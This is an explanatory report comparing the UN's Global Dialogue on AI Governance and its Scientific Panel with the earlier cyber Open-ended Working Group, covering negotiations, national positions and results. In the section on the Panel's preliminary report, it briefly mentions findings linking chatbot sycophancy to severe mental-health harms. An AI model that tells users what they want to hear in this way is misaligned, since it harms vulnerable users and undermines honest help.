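# The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance compared with the cyber Open-ended Working Group

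## What did the General Assembly create in August 2025, and where did it come from?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting on how to govern artificial intelligence. A natural comparison is the cyber Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), where all UN member states could discuss an earlier technology until July 2025. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Neither body can make binding rules. The Panel's 40 experts present a report to the Dialogue each year.

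The General Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs. It can found bodies, appoint their members, assign work to the Secretary-General and settle the budget. But the UN Charter lets it only discuss states' behavior and make recommendations about it, so resolution 79/325 did not oblige any government to regulate AI or to stop doing anything.

The Assembly adopted the AI text by consensus, meaning without a vote, because no state objected. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support, since a state that dislikes a text can let it pass and then "disassociate" itself, on the record, from some or all of it. Chairs often test for consensus in advance with a silence procedure, in which they circulate a draft and treat it as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. *Letter from the co-facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025) put the fourth revision through this procedure, giving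 delegations until 1 p.m. on 18 July. Somebody presumably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) has a fifth revision, dated 1 August, attached.

### The Advisory Body and the Compact

The idea of the two bodies predates the negotiation. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, and they served in a personal capacity, so their advice committed no government. They released their final report on 19 September 2024. The accompanying press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), described the report as a blueprint for addressing AI's risks and sharing its benefits. The report made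 seven recommendations, only two of which became institutions in resolution 79/325.

| Advisory Body's recommendation, 2024 | Counterpart in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | The Panel (paragraphs 1–3) |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | The Dialogue (paragraphs 4–8) |
| AI standards exchange | No exchange; compatibility of governance approaches is a theme of the Dialogue |
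| Capacity development network | No network; a theme of the Dialogue, and encouragement to UN agencies to help (paragraph 9) |
| Global fund for AI | No fund; an appeal for donations to run the Panel and Dialogue (paragraph 11) |
| Global AI data framework | No framework; open data is part of one theme |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | No office; support from existing resources (paragraph 10) |

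The resolution left out the proposals that needed a fund or new permanent staff. Mishra and Manger (2025) reported in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the UN was still exploring voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity-building in September 2025, including a global fund. The Advisory Body had also discussed an international AI agency but did not include it in its seven recommendations.

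On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body's final report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. The Pact included the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital matters in general, as an annex. In the Compact, member states decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments had already been negotiating that text, so the final report could not have been its source, but the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 came early enough to influence it.

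### Eight months of drafts

The Compact left nearly everything about the two bodies open, including who would choose the experts and what the Dialogue would produce. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) that in November 2024 General Assembly President Philémon Yang asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks. The United Nations' official timeline, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists a first consultation on 17 January 2025, followed by five readings of a "zero draft" and three of its first revision. Stakeholders, the UN's word for participants other than governments (companies, civil society, academics, technical bodies), could submit written views during three weeks in February. The UN also held a consultation for them on 18 February and an information session on 2 April.

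The zero draft of 19 March, which the International Chamber of Commerce reproduced with comments from business (ICC, 2025), proposed a more elaborate Panel than the one states eventually accepted. The Secretary-General would have appointed an expert committee of 20 to run the work, and the Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups. By May the negotiators had moved to a single panel of 40 and a separate appointment committee, with half the committee's members nominated by states and half chosen by the Secretary-General, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a project that follows digital governance for civil society. Revision 2, on 4 June, dropped the appointment committee, so the Secretary-General would propose 40 names and the Assembly would appoint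 them.

States added the exclusion of military AI late in the negotiations and then widened it. The two ambassadors did not mention it in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* of 28 February 2025. Revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (4 June) included the phrase "in the non-military domain" in its opening, but only to describe the Compact. Revision 3 (24 June) applied the limit to the resolution itself, which would "not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Revision 4 (17 July) extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept that wording. States gave no test for systems with both civilian and military uses, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers many AI systems.

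The role of stakeholders changed in a less orderly way. In February the ambassadors had proposed linked tracks, one for governments and one for everybody. ICC disliked the idea of separate discussions and asked for the Compact's wording, a platform for "governments and all relevant stakeholders". Revision 2 included almost exactly that wording, but it also reduced the format to one multi-stakeholder plenary meeting with a high-level segment for governments, plus thematic discussions. The final text kept that format. The zero draft's sentence opening the Dialogue to all member states, observers and relevant stakeholders was dropped. The Assembly did not specify in the final text how stakeholders are admitted or who may refuse them.

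Stakeholders such as companies and civil society also ended up with a smaller role in paragraph 8, which covers what governments should eventually agree. In revision 2 this was only a chapter on AI governance within the planned review of the Compact. Revision 3 changed it to a full General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In revision 4 the resolution became a negotiated declaration, which stakeholders could endorse. The final text removed that option and has governments reach "common understandings" through consultations, taking stakeholders' contributions into account. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern across international AI forums, where many kinds of participants take part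 but states still decide the agenda and the commitments.

The digital-rights organisation Global Partners Digital criticised the text while it could still be changed. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), dated 17 June, called revision 2 "a clear regression". The organisation wanted stakeholders to help select the Panel, a Dialogue that involved them throughout and avoided purely state-negotiated outcomes, and formal links to UN human-rights bodies such as the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights. It also warned that the military exclusion could exclude dual-use systems.

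The final text left most of this unaddressed. The Secretary-General and the Assembly kept control of the selection, although the text provides for a published open call and makes disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory, when it was only encouraged in revision 2. The single plenary remained. Human rights is one of the Dialogue's themes, as in June, but there are no links to the human-rights bodies. The military exclusion became stricter. The result on outcomes is mixed, since governments alone will agree the common understandings, but these are much lighter than the resolution envisaged in revision 3.

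Opposing pressure from developing countries helps to explain this. Negotiating as the Group of 77 and China, they had told the ambassadors in June that they could not support the draft, and their position centred on the primacy of member states. At the adoption, Iran listed the group's unsuccessful requests: a plenary through which governments would engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, fellowships for developing countries, and a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years. The ambassadors could not have satisfied both sides, whose demands on the Dialogue's outcome were direct opposites.

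### The text of resolution 79/325

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), has twelve operative paragraphs on fewer than four pages.

Paragraphs 1 to 3 set up the Panel. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they produce one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe what the evidence implies for governments but not tell them what to do. They synthesise existing research rather than commission their own. They may also write thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The members elect up to three Vice-Chairs and two Co-Chairs, who must come from a developing and a developed country respectively. The Co-Chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel presents its report at the Dialogue.

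Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and, if appointed, keep the disclosure up to date. The Secretary-General runs the open call and recommends a list of 40 to the Assembly, weighing expertise, discipline, geography and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The nationality cap first appeared in revision 3, was dropped from revision 4, which capped only affiliations, and returned in the final text along with "due consideration" for states' nominees. At the adoption, Britain said it read the cap as a means to geographic balance, not as giving any country a right to a seat.

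Paragraphs 4 to 8 deal with the Dialogue. Its purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices, with a view to helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, and to closing digital divides. The Assembly gave it seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to high-performance computing
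- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of different approaches to governing AI
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026, alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which paragraph 7 does not require states to approve. The only task that calls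 for agreement among governments is in paragraph 8. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations on the common understandings, which then feed into the review of the Compact.

Under paragraph 10 of the resolution, the Secretary-General must staff both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". In paragraph 11, the Assembly appeals for voluntary contributions, which donors must make public. In the speech-recognition transcript *General Assembly* (United Nations, 2025), a Secretariat official puts part of the cost at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. The estimate excluded travel, and the official said that much of the rest could not be estimated until the format of the meetings was settled. Mishra and Manger point out that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is central to running both bodies, had secured only a handful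 of posts.

Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The zero draft would have required a review. The softer wording leaves it unclear what happens if the Assembly never decides.

### From consensus to a vote

The UN's library entry for the draft resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), lists the President of the General Assembly as the submitter. Some accounts credit the United States instead, including Muchai's *UN General Assembly finally adopts US-sponsored AI Modalities Resolution*, which also gives the resolution 123 co-sponsors. The mistake probably comes from confusion with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States led and more than 120 other states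 backed (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

On 26 August 2025, the United States was much less supportive of the resolution than a sponsor would be. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for bringing the text to consensus and did not ask for a vote, but rejected "efforts by global bodies to assert undue influence over AI governance". The delegate also disassociated the country from the references to gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, and described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. The United States objected to paragraph 8 as well, arguing that common understandings were unnecessary and would hinder frank discussion. Argentina disassociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future.

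Other governments joined the consensus with reservations. The European Union was "not entirely satisfied". Russia welcomed the result but insisted on the military exclusion, saying that existing forums, such as the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, already dealt with military uses. The Group of 77 and China (2025) called the text balanced but warned that the group's flexibility did not mean giving up its priorities, including "a clear outcome for the dialogue".

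The consensus ended before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The Panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres announced his 40 names on 4 February 2026, and the list in IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026) includes two nominations each from the United States and Germany, the most the cap allows. When the Assembly considered the list on 12 February, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

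The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained; the other 72 member states are not in the count. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing a possible conflict of interest through a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, a state could not reject just one nominee.

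The members' terms run until 11 February 2029. Their Co-Chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The two have since briefed the General Assembly, as paragraph 1 provides.

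## What did the first Dialogue produce, and what must the second one do?

States adopted no text at the first Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its main written results are a preliminary report by the Panel, which makes no policy recommendations, and a summary by the two Co-Chairs. Governments have a harder task at the second Dialogue, in May 2027, where they are supposed to agree on common understandings about AI governance.

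### Preparing for Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States was absent, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

Informal consultations began on 13 January 2026 under the first Co-Chairs, UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Over six months they received more than 1,500 written submissions. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building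 first, meaning help with skills, institutions and computing power, while most other groups put safety first. This is not very surprising, since most member states have little AI industry of their own.

The Group of 77 also asked the Co-Chairs to avoid simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to cover two rooms, and to give governments more time in plenary. The Co-Chairs could not fully meet these requests. The first two thematic sessions are scheduled for the same two hours in the programme, which eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces.

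### Two days at Palexpo

The Co-Chairs condensed the resolution's seven themes into four clusters: the opportunities and implications of AI, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. On the first morning, the Panel had one hour to present its report, governments had two hours for statements, and stakeholders had one hour. Governments resumed their statements on the second afternoon for another 90 minutes. A mixed plenary called the "Dialogue of Dialogues" then covered how the UN meeting could connect the many other forums on AI.

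In his closing speech, Tammsaar said the Dialogue had more than 4,200 registered participants from 1,800 entities and nearly 170 member states, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats lower figures from the Co-Chairs' later summary: more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The lower figures are probably closer to the number who came, because Tammsaar was counting registrations. On those figures, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

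Secretary-General Guterres made his own proposals at the opening. Tanner and colleagues list an AI Child Safety Pledge, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and a switch to renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030. Governments did not have to respond to any of these.

The practical results were modest. The Co-Chairs set up an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and stakeholders list existing projects, hoping to find partners. UN agencies also presented an expanded directory of their AI work. It contains 623 capacity-building initiatives from 66 UN entities, but only 87 involve more than one entity, so the agencies could coordinate much more before anyone creates a new body.

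### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel's Co-Chairs, Bengio and Ressa, presented a report that covers seven areas, from the technical trajectory of AI to child safety. Its starting point is a dilemma about evidence: governments need it to make good policy, but by the time it is clear, acting on it may be too late. Among the findings that Tanner and colleagues pick out are these:

- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else.
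- The capacity of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to do software work doubles every four to seven months. Reliable methods for controlling them lag behind.
- There are documented links between chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and severe mental-health harms.
- The AI divide is a matter of who can influence the technology's development, as well as who has access to it.

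The Panel also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument. Most are voluntary and operate at company level, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, saying that this would politicise the Panel's work. The resolution's phrase "non-prescriptive" gave them little room to do so anyway. So governments could each take what suited them from the report. The Group of 77 and China said that it confirmed developing countries' long-standing concerns about the concentration of computing power and expertise. Tammsaar emphasised that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to verify and govern them. Both readings are accurate, but they support different priorities.

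### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them needs investment and cooperation. The third is respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

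Few governments would object to any of this, partly because none of it specifies who should do what or who should pay. The Co-Chairs also recorded that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences cover most of the questions that a negotiation would have to settle.

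Because no state adopted the summary, a government can ignore any sentence it dislikes. The summary is mainly useful as input to the talks on common understandings. López told reporters in Geneva that those talks would be based on the summary and the Panel's report, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

### What governments want

The United States opposes global governance of AI in principle. On 24 September 2025, the day before the launch, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his country rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The administration believes international bodies favour burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China has growing influence over them. It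 would rather set standards by exporting American technology. It is also sceptical of the large-scale risks that other governments cite as grounds for common rules, and Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

He was blunter at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, eight days after the United States voted against the Panel's members. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports a small qualification by June, when a State Department official opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating on real-world harms.

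The United States attended in Geneva, but at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. She offered to share American AI through bilateral diplomacy. She neither attacks nor endorses the Dialogue in the UN's transcript, which breaks off during her last sentence. Attending was friendlier than staying away, but she gave no sign there that Washington now wants the UN to produce rules.

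China takes nearly the opposite position. It wants the UN to be the "main channel" of AI governance, and Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that rule-making could not be left to wealthy nations (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In Geneva, its ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). China also has its own interests here, since standards made by international consensus would dilute American influence, as CSIS points out. CSIS adds that Ma's complaints about "technological barriers" were clearly aimed at American export controls.

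But China is also working outside the UN. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Ma had said that the organisation and the Dialogue would reinforce each other. Experts in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were less impressed, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed.

The Group of 77 and China sees AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The group wants voluntary financing, technology transfer and lasting support for universities and regulators. It argues that principles such as transparency and human oversight are essential, but that countries need concrete support to implement them. Indonesia's minister summarized this as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan asked for progress on the proposed Global Fund for AI. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the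 General Assembly, told reporters that the fund would be set up before the second Dialogue, but could not give an amount.

The European Union wants AI governance to start from international human rights law. Its Geneva statement, published as EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), also asks for a Panel free of outside pressure and for effective participation by stakeholders. The EU argues, partly on commercial grounds, that people will not adopt technology they do not trust, and that without adoption there will be no innovation. It also fears a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue technological advances regardless of the consequences.

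*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, looks for common ground in the national statements. It finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred explicitly to international human rights law. It concludes that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach. It does not find common ground in basic governance principles either, since governments often called for coordination but said little about where it should happen. It argues that only one recurring theme could produce commitments, which is access to AI technology together with the capacity to govern it.

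Their evidence on human rights is stronger for groups than for individual countries. Uruguay read out the Group of 77 statement, which does not mention human rights, but invoked them in its own statement. Two other members of the group, India and Indonesia, also endorsed human rights in Geneva. So the omission seems to reflect what a very large group could agree to say together. That is still bad news for the second Dialogue, where all member states will try to agree on a text. The Co-Chairs could list human rights as an area of convergence because they did not need anyone's approval.

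### Criticisms of the first session

The most common complaint is that the talks were too general. Some experts in Tanner and colleagues' account found them abstract and high-level, although others saw the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. López also said in her closing speech that she hoped there would be more time to hear all the speakers, and the organisers then had to clear the room because the meeting had overrun.

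Tammsaar replied that the Assembly had prescribed the two days and the seven topics, and that the first Dialogue could only set the scene. This is fair, but the same limits apply to the second Dialogue. If governments are to agree on anything in New York, they will have to work out most of it before they arrive.

Civil-society groups sent the Co-Chairs procedural recommendations on 16 April, in a letter that Derechos Digitales published as *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the meeting, five civil-society coalitions and networks published a joint account of the gaps they want the second Dialogue to address, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The Co-Chairs answer such concerns by citing 1,800 entities, 1,500 submissions and 24 side events. These figures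 are good evidence that stakeholders had access but weaker evidence that they had influence, because governments alone will agree the common understandings.

Supporters argue mainly that the Dialogue is inclusive. Tammsaar recalled Guterres telling the Co-Chairs that, until recently, more than 100 countries were not involved in international AI affairs. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society and academics, adds that appointing Co-Chairs from two small countries moved the discussion away from the Western states that usually dominate it.

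A more ambitious defence is that the Dialogue can help smaller coalitions even if the 193 states agree on little. Baerbock argued that groups of countries need not wait for a global structure before acting. Chatham House accepts that the UN cannot impose constraints on the United States or China, but thinks the UN can help other countries make their rules compatible. It points to Costa Rica's suggestion in Geneva of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This would involve shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible systems for reporting incidents, so that a company could show compliance in several countries without repeating the same tests. Governments could adopt these technical measures without first agreeing on who should govern AI.

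### The task for 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its Co-Chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting, and the Panel is also preparing shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

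Williams and Cha must complete the consultations on common understandings in time for the Compact review in September 2027. They have less time than their predecessors, Tammsaar and López. They took office on 16 October 2026, 199 days before the second Dialogue, while Tammsaar counted 248 days of work before the first. They also need governments to agree, which their predecessors did not.

Child protection looks like one of the easier subjects to agree on. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies it as a theme that stood out in the summary, and Tammsaar thought governments could put aside political differences over it. Strickland and the EU raised it in Geneva. Access to technology has wider support among developing countries, but it costs money, and the Trump administration has been cutting funds for international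 bodies. The United States also objected in 2025 to having any common understandings at all.

Guterres has asked for much more than the resolution does. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that governments should use the Dialogue and the Panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and common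 methods of verifying risks.

His deadline falls about two months after the Compact review, so the common understandings could serve as a first step. But the resolution asks governments only to agree on priority areas, which is far less than a testing regime with independent oversight. American policy is also moving in another direction. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

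Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to pursue the plan. Chatham House notes that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could make it less of a priority.

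## How did the cyber OEWG work, and what did it achieve?

The cyber OEWG of 2021–2025 adopted four reports by consensus, created a global directory of cyber security contacts and agreed on a permanent successor. It added no norms to the 11 on state behaviour that a much smaller group had written in 2015. Its members also failed to agree on how international law applies in the hardest cases, such as cyber operations during a war.

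"Open-ended" refers to who may take part, not how long the group lasts, and this one had a five-year mandate. According to Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy*, the public meetings of an open-ended group are open to all UN member and observer states, intergovernmental organisations, and NGOs with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC). Only member states take decisions.

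### From expert groups to a forum for every state

Russia brought cyber security to the General Assembly in 1998. It wanted a binding agreement, but other states would not accept one. From 2004 the Assembly instead set up a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). Experts from selected states met in private and could issue a substantive report only if all agreed.

| Body | Years | Result |
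|---|---|---|
| First GGE | 2004–05 | No agreement |
| Second GGE | 2009–10 | Short report recommending more talks on norms |
| Third GGE | 2012–13 | Agreement that international law applies to cyberspace |
| Fourth GGE | 2014–15 | The 11 norms |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–17 | No agreement |
| Sixth GGE | 2019–21 | Guidance on putting the norms into practice |
| First OEWG | 2019–21 | Consensus report, open to all states |
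| Second OEWG | 2021–25 | Three annual reports, a final report and a permanent successor |

The fourth GGE, with experts from 20 states, wrote the voluntary norms that UN cyber diplomacy still relies on. Under one norm, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under another, a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" (quoted in Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*). This wording lets a state argue that its own attack was lawful. Under a third, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy.

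The General Assembly welcomed the fourth GGE's report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. The report's norms are now part of the framework of responsible state behaviour, together with international law, confidence-building measures (steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding between states) and capacity-building. Even so, Iran and Cuba later questioned the norms' legitimacy because so few states had negotiated them.

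After the fifth GGE failed in 2017, Russia proposed a working group open to all member states, while the United States proposed another GGE. The Assembly created both in December 2018. Russia's resolution 73/27 passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American resolution 73/266 passed by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions (Mráz and Filipová 2026, *Regular Institutional Dialogue*). At least 64 of the 193 member states must have voted for both.

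The two bodies each reached consensus in 2021, but following both strained small delegations, and many states began asking for a single forum. By then the Assembly had already created the second OEWG through resolution 75/240, which 50 states had voted against in committee.

### Fifty-five days of talks

The second OEWG held 11 formal sessions of five days each in New York between December 2021 and July 2025. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 105 meetings and 3,210 statements by states. Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group throughout.

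The agenda had six topics: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures, capacity-building, and the future of UN talks on the subject. States would discuss these for one or two sessions and then meet in July to negotiate a report. Gafoor sent out questions in advance and left the most divisive points until late. Mráz and Filipová credit this approach with preventing early deadlock.

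The annual reports also let states add to the agreed text gradually. After a ransomware attack in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, states included ransomware in the 2023 report. In 2024 they added commercially available hacking tools, a few months after Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a smaller initiative on the same problem. Louise Marie Hurel, one of six experts assessing the group in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, sees this as building consensus incrementally.

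States took months to agree on rules for stakeholder participation. They had kept most stakeholders out of the first OEWG's formal sessions, and disagreement about access stopped the second OEWG from adopting its programme of work at the start. Gafoor's compromise passed a silence procedure in April 2022. NGOs with ECOSOC status could attend, but other organisations had to apply under a non-objection rule, which let any state exclude them without giving a reason. Stakeholders who were admitted could speak at a dedicated session and submit papers, but could not take part in negotiations.

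### What the group produced

The most practical result is the points-of-contact directory, launched on 9 May 2024. Each government can list the officials others should contact during a serious cyber incident. The UN Secretariat tests the contacts every six months, and Gafoor organised a simulation exercise in March 2025. But participation is voluntary, and states disagree about how useful the directory has been, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

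States also agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures, including stronger partnerships between governments and companies. James Lewis, a veteran of the field, considers these largely symbolic. In RUSI's *UN Norms*, he compares them with Cold War agreements, under which rivals gave each other notice of military activities and accepted numerical limits. Cyber operations depend on secrecy, so prior notice has no obvious equivalent. Lewis adds that most of the information shared under the measures passes between countries that were never likely to attack each other.

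The group held a first global roundtable on capacity-building in May 2024, and a fellowship programme brought dozens of women diplomats to New York. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that women reached parity in attendance and speaking at several meetings. States also agreed to build a web portal for information on training and assistance. African and Arab states wanted a UN voluntary fund for capacity-building, but the United States opposed any new mechanism, citing the UN's financial crisis. States left the proposal for the successor body to discuss further.

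The group also encouraged governments to publish their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. More than 35 states and the African Union have done so. These statements commit a government to an interpretation that others can quote back to it. Nemanja Malisevic of Microsoft, who is otherwise critical of the OEWG, told Digital Watch that the statements were its most substantive contribution. Much of the work took place outside the formal sessions. Talita Dias, another of RUSI's experts, gives more credit to side events and parallel discussions than to the annual reports.

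Agreeing on a successor took most of the five years. France and its partners wanted a permanent "Programme of Action" focused on implementing existing commitments, while Russia preferred to keep the OEWG format. In December 2022 the Assembly again passed rival resolutions, one from each side, which raised the prospect of two parallel bodies. Many delegations wanted to avoid that, so they moved towards a compromise. In 2023 they agreed on a single permanent forum, in 2024 on most of its structure, and in July 2025 on the rest. The full title of the new forum, the Global Mechanism, has more than 20 words because it combines French and Russian suggestions.

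### Where states could not agree

The OEWG's mandate made further work on norms a priority, but states never agreed on a new norm. Western governments wanted to implement the existing 11 first. Russia, Iran, Cuba and others argued that voluntary norms were inadequate, and some of them wanted a treaty. Other states, including Singapore and South Africa, saw no need to choose between implementing existing norms and developing new ones. The group accepted in its reports that both can proceed in parallel, but neither side changed its position as a result.

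Gafoor had also drafted a checklist of practical steps for following the 11 norms. It had broad support, but Russia and Iran opposed adopting it, saying states had not discussed it fully. States left it for the Global Mechanism to finish. Allison Pytlak, writing for RUSI, attributes the deferral to a wider bargain over what the final report would say about new norms.

International law was even more divisive. The final report, which the UN OEWG (2025) adopted on 11 July, reaffirms that the UN Charter applies and that states must not use force or intervene in each other's affairs. It is harder to decide which cyber operations break those rules. Under the first draft, a cyber operation could be a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a conventional operation that counts as one. The EU, Britain, Australia and South Korea supported this test. Russia, Cuba and Iran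 wanted it removed, and the final report omits it, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

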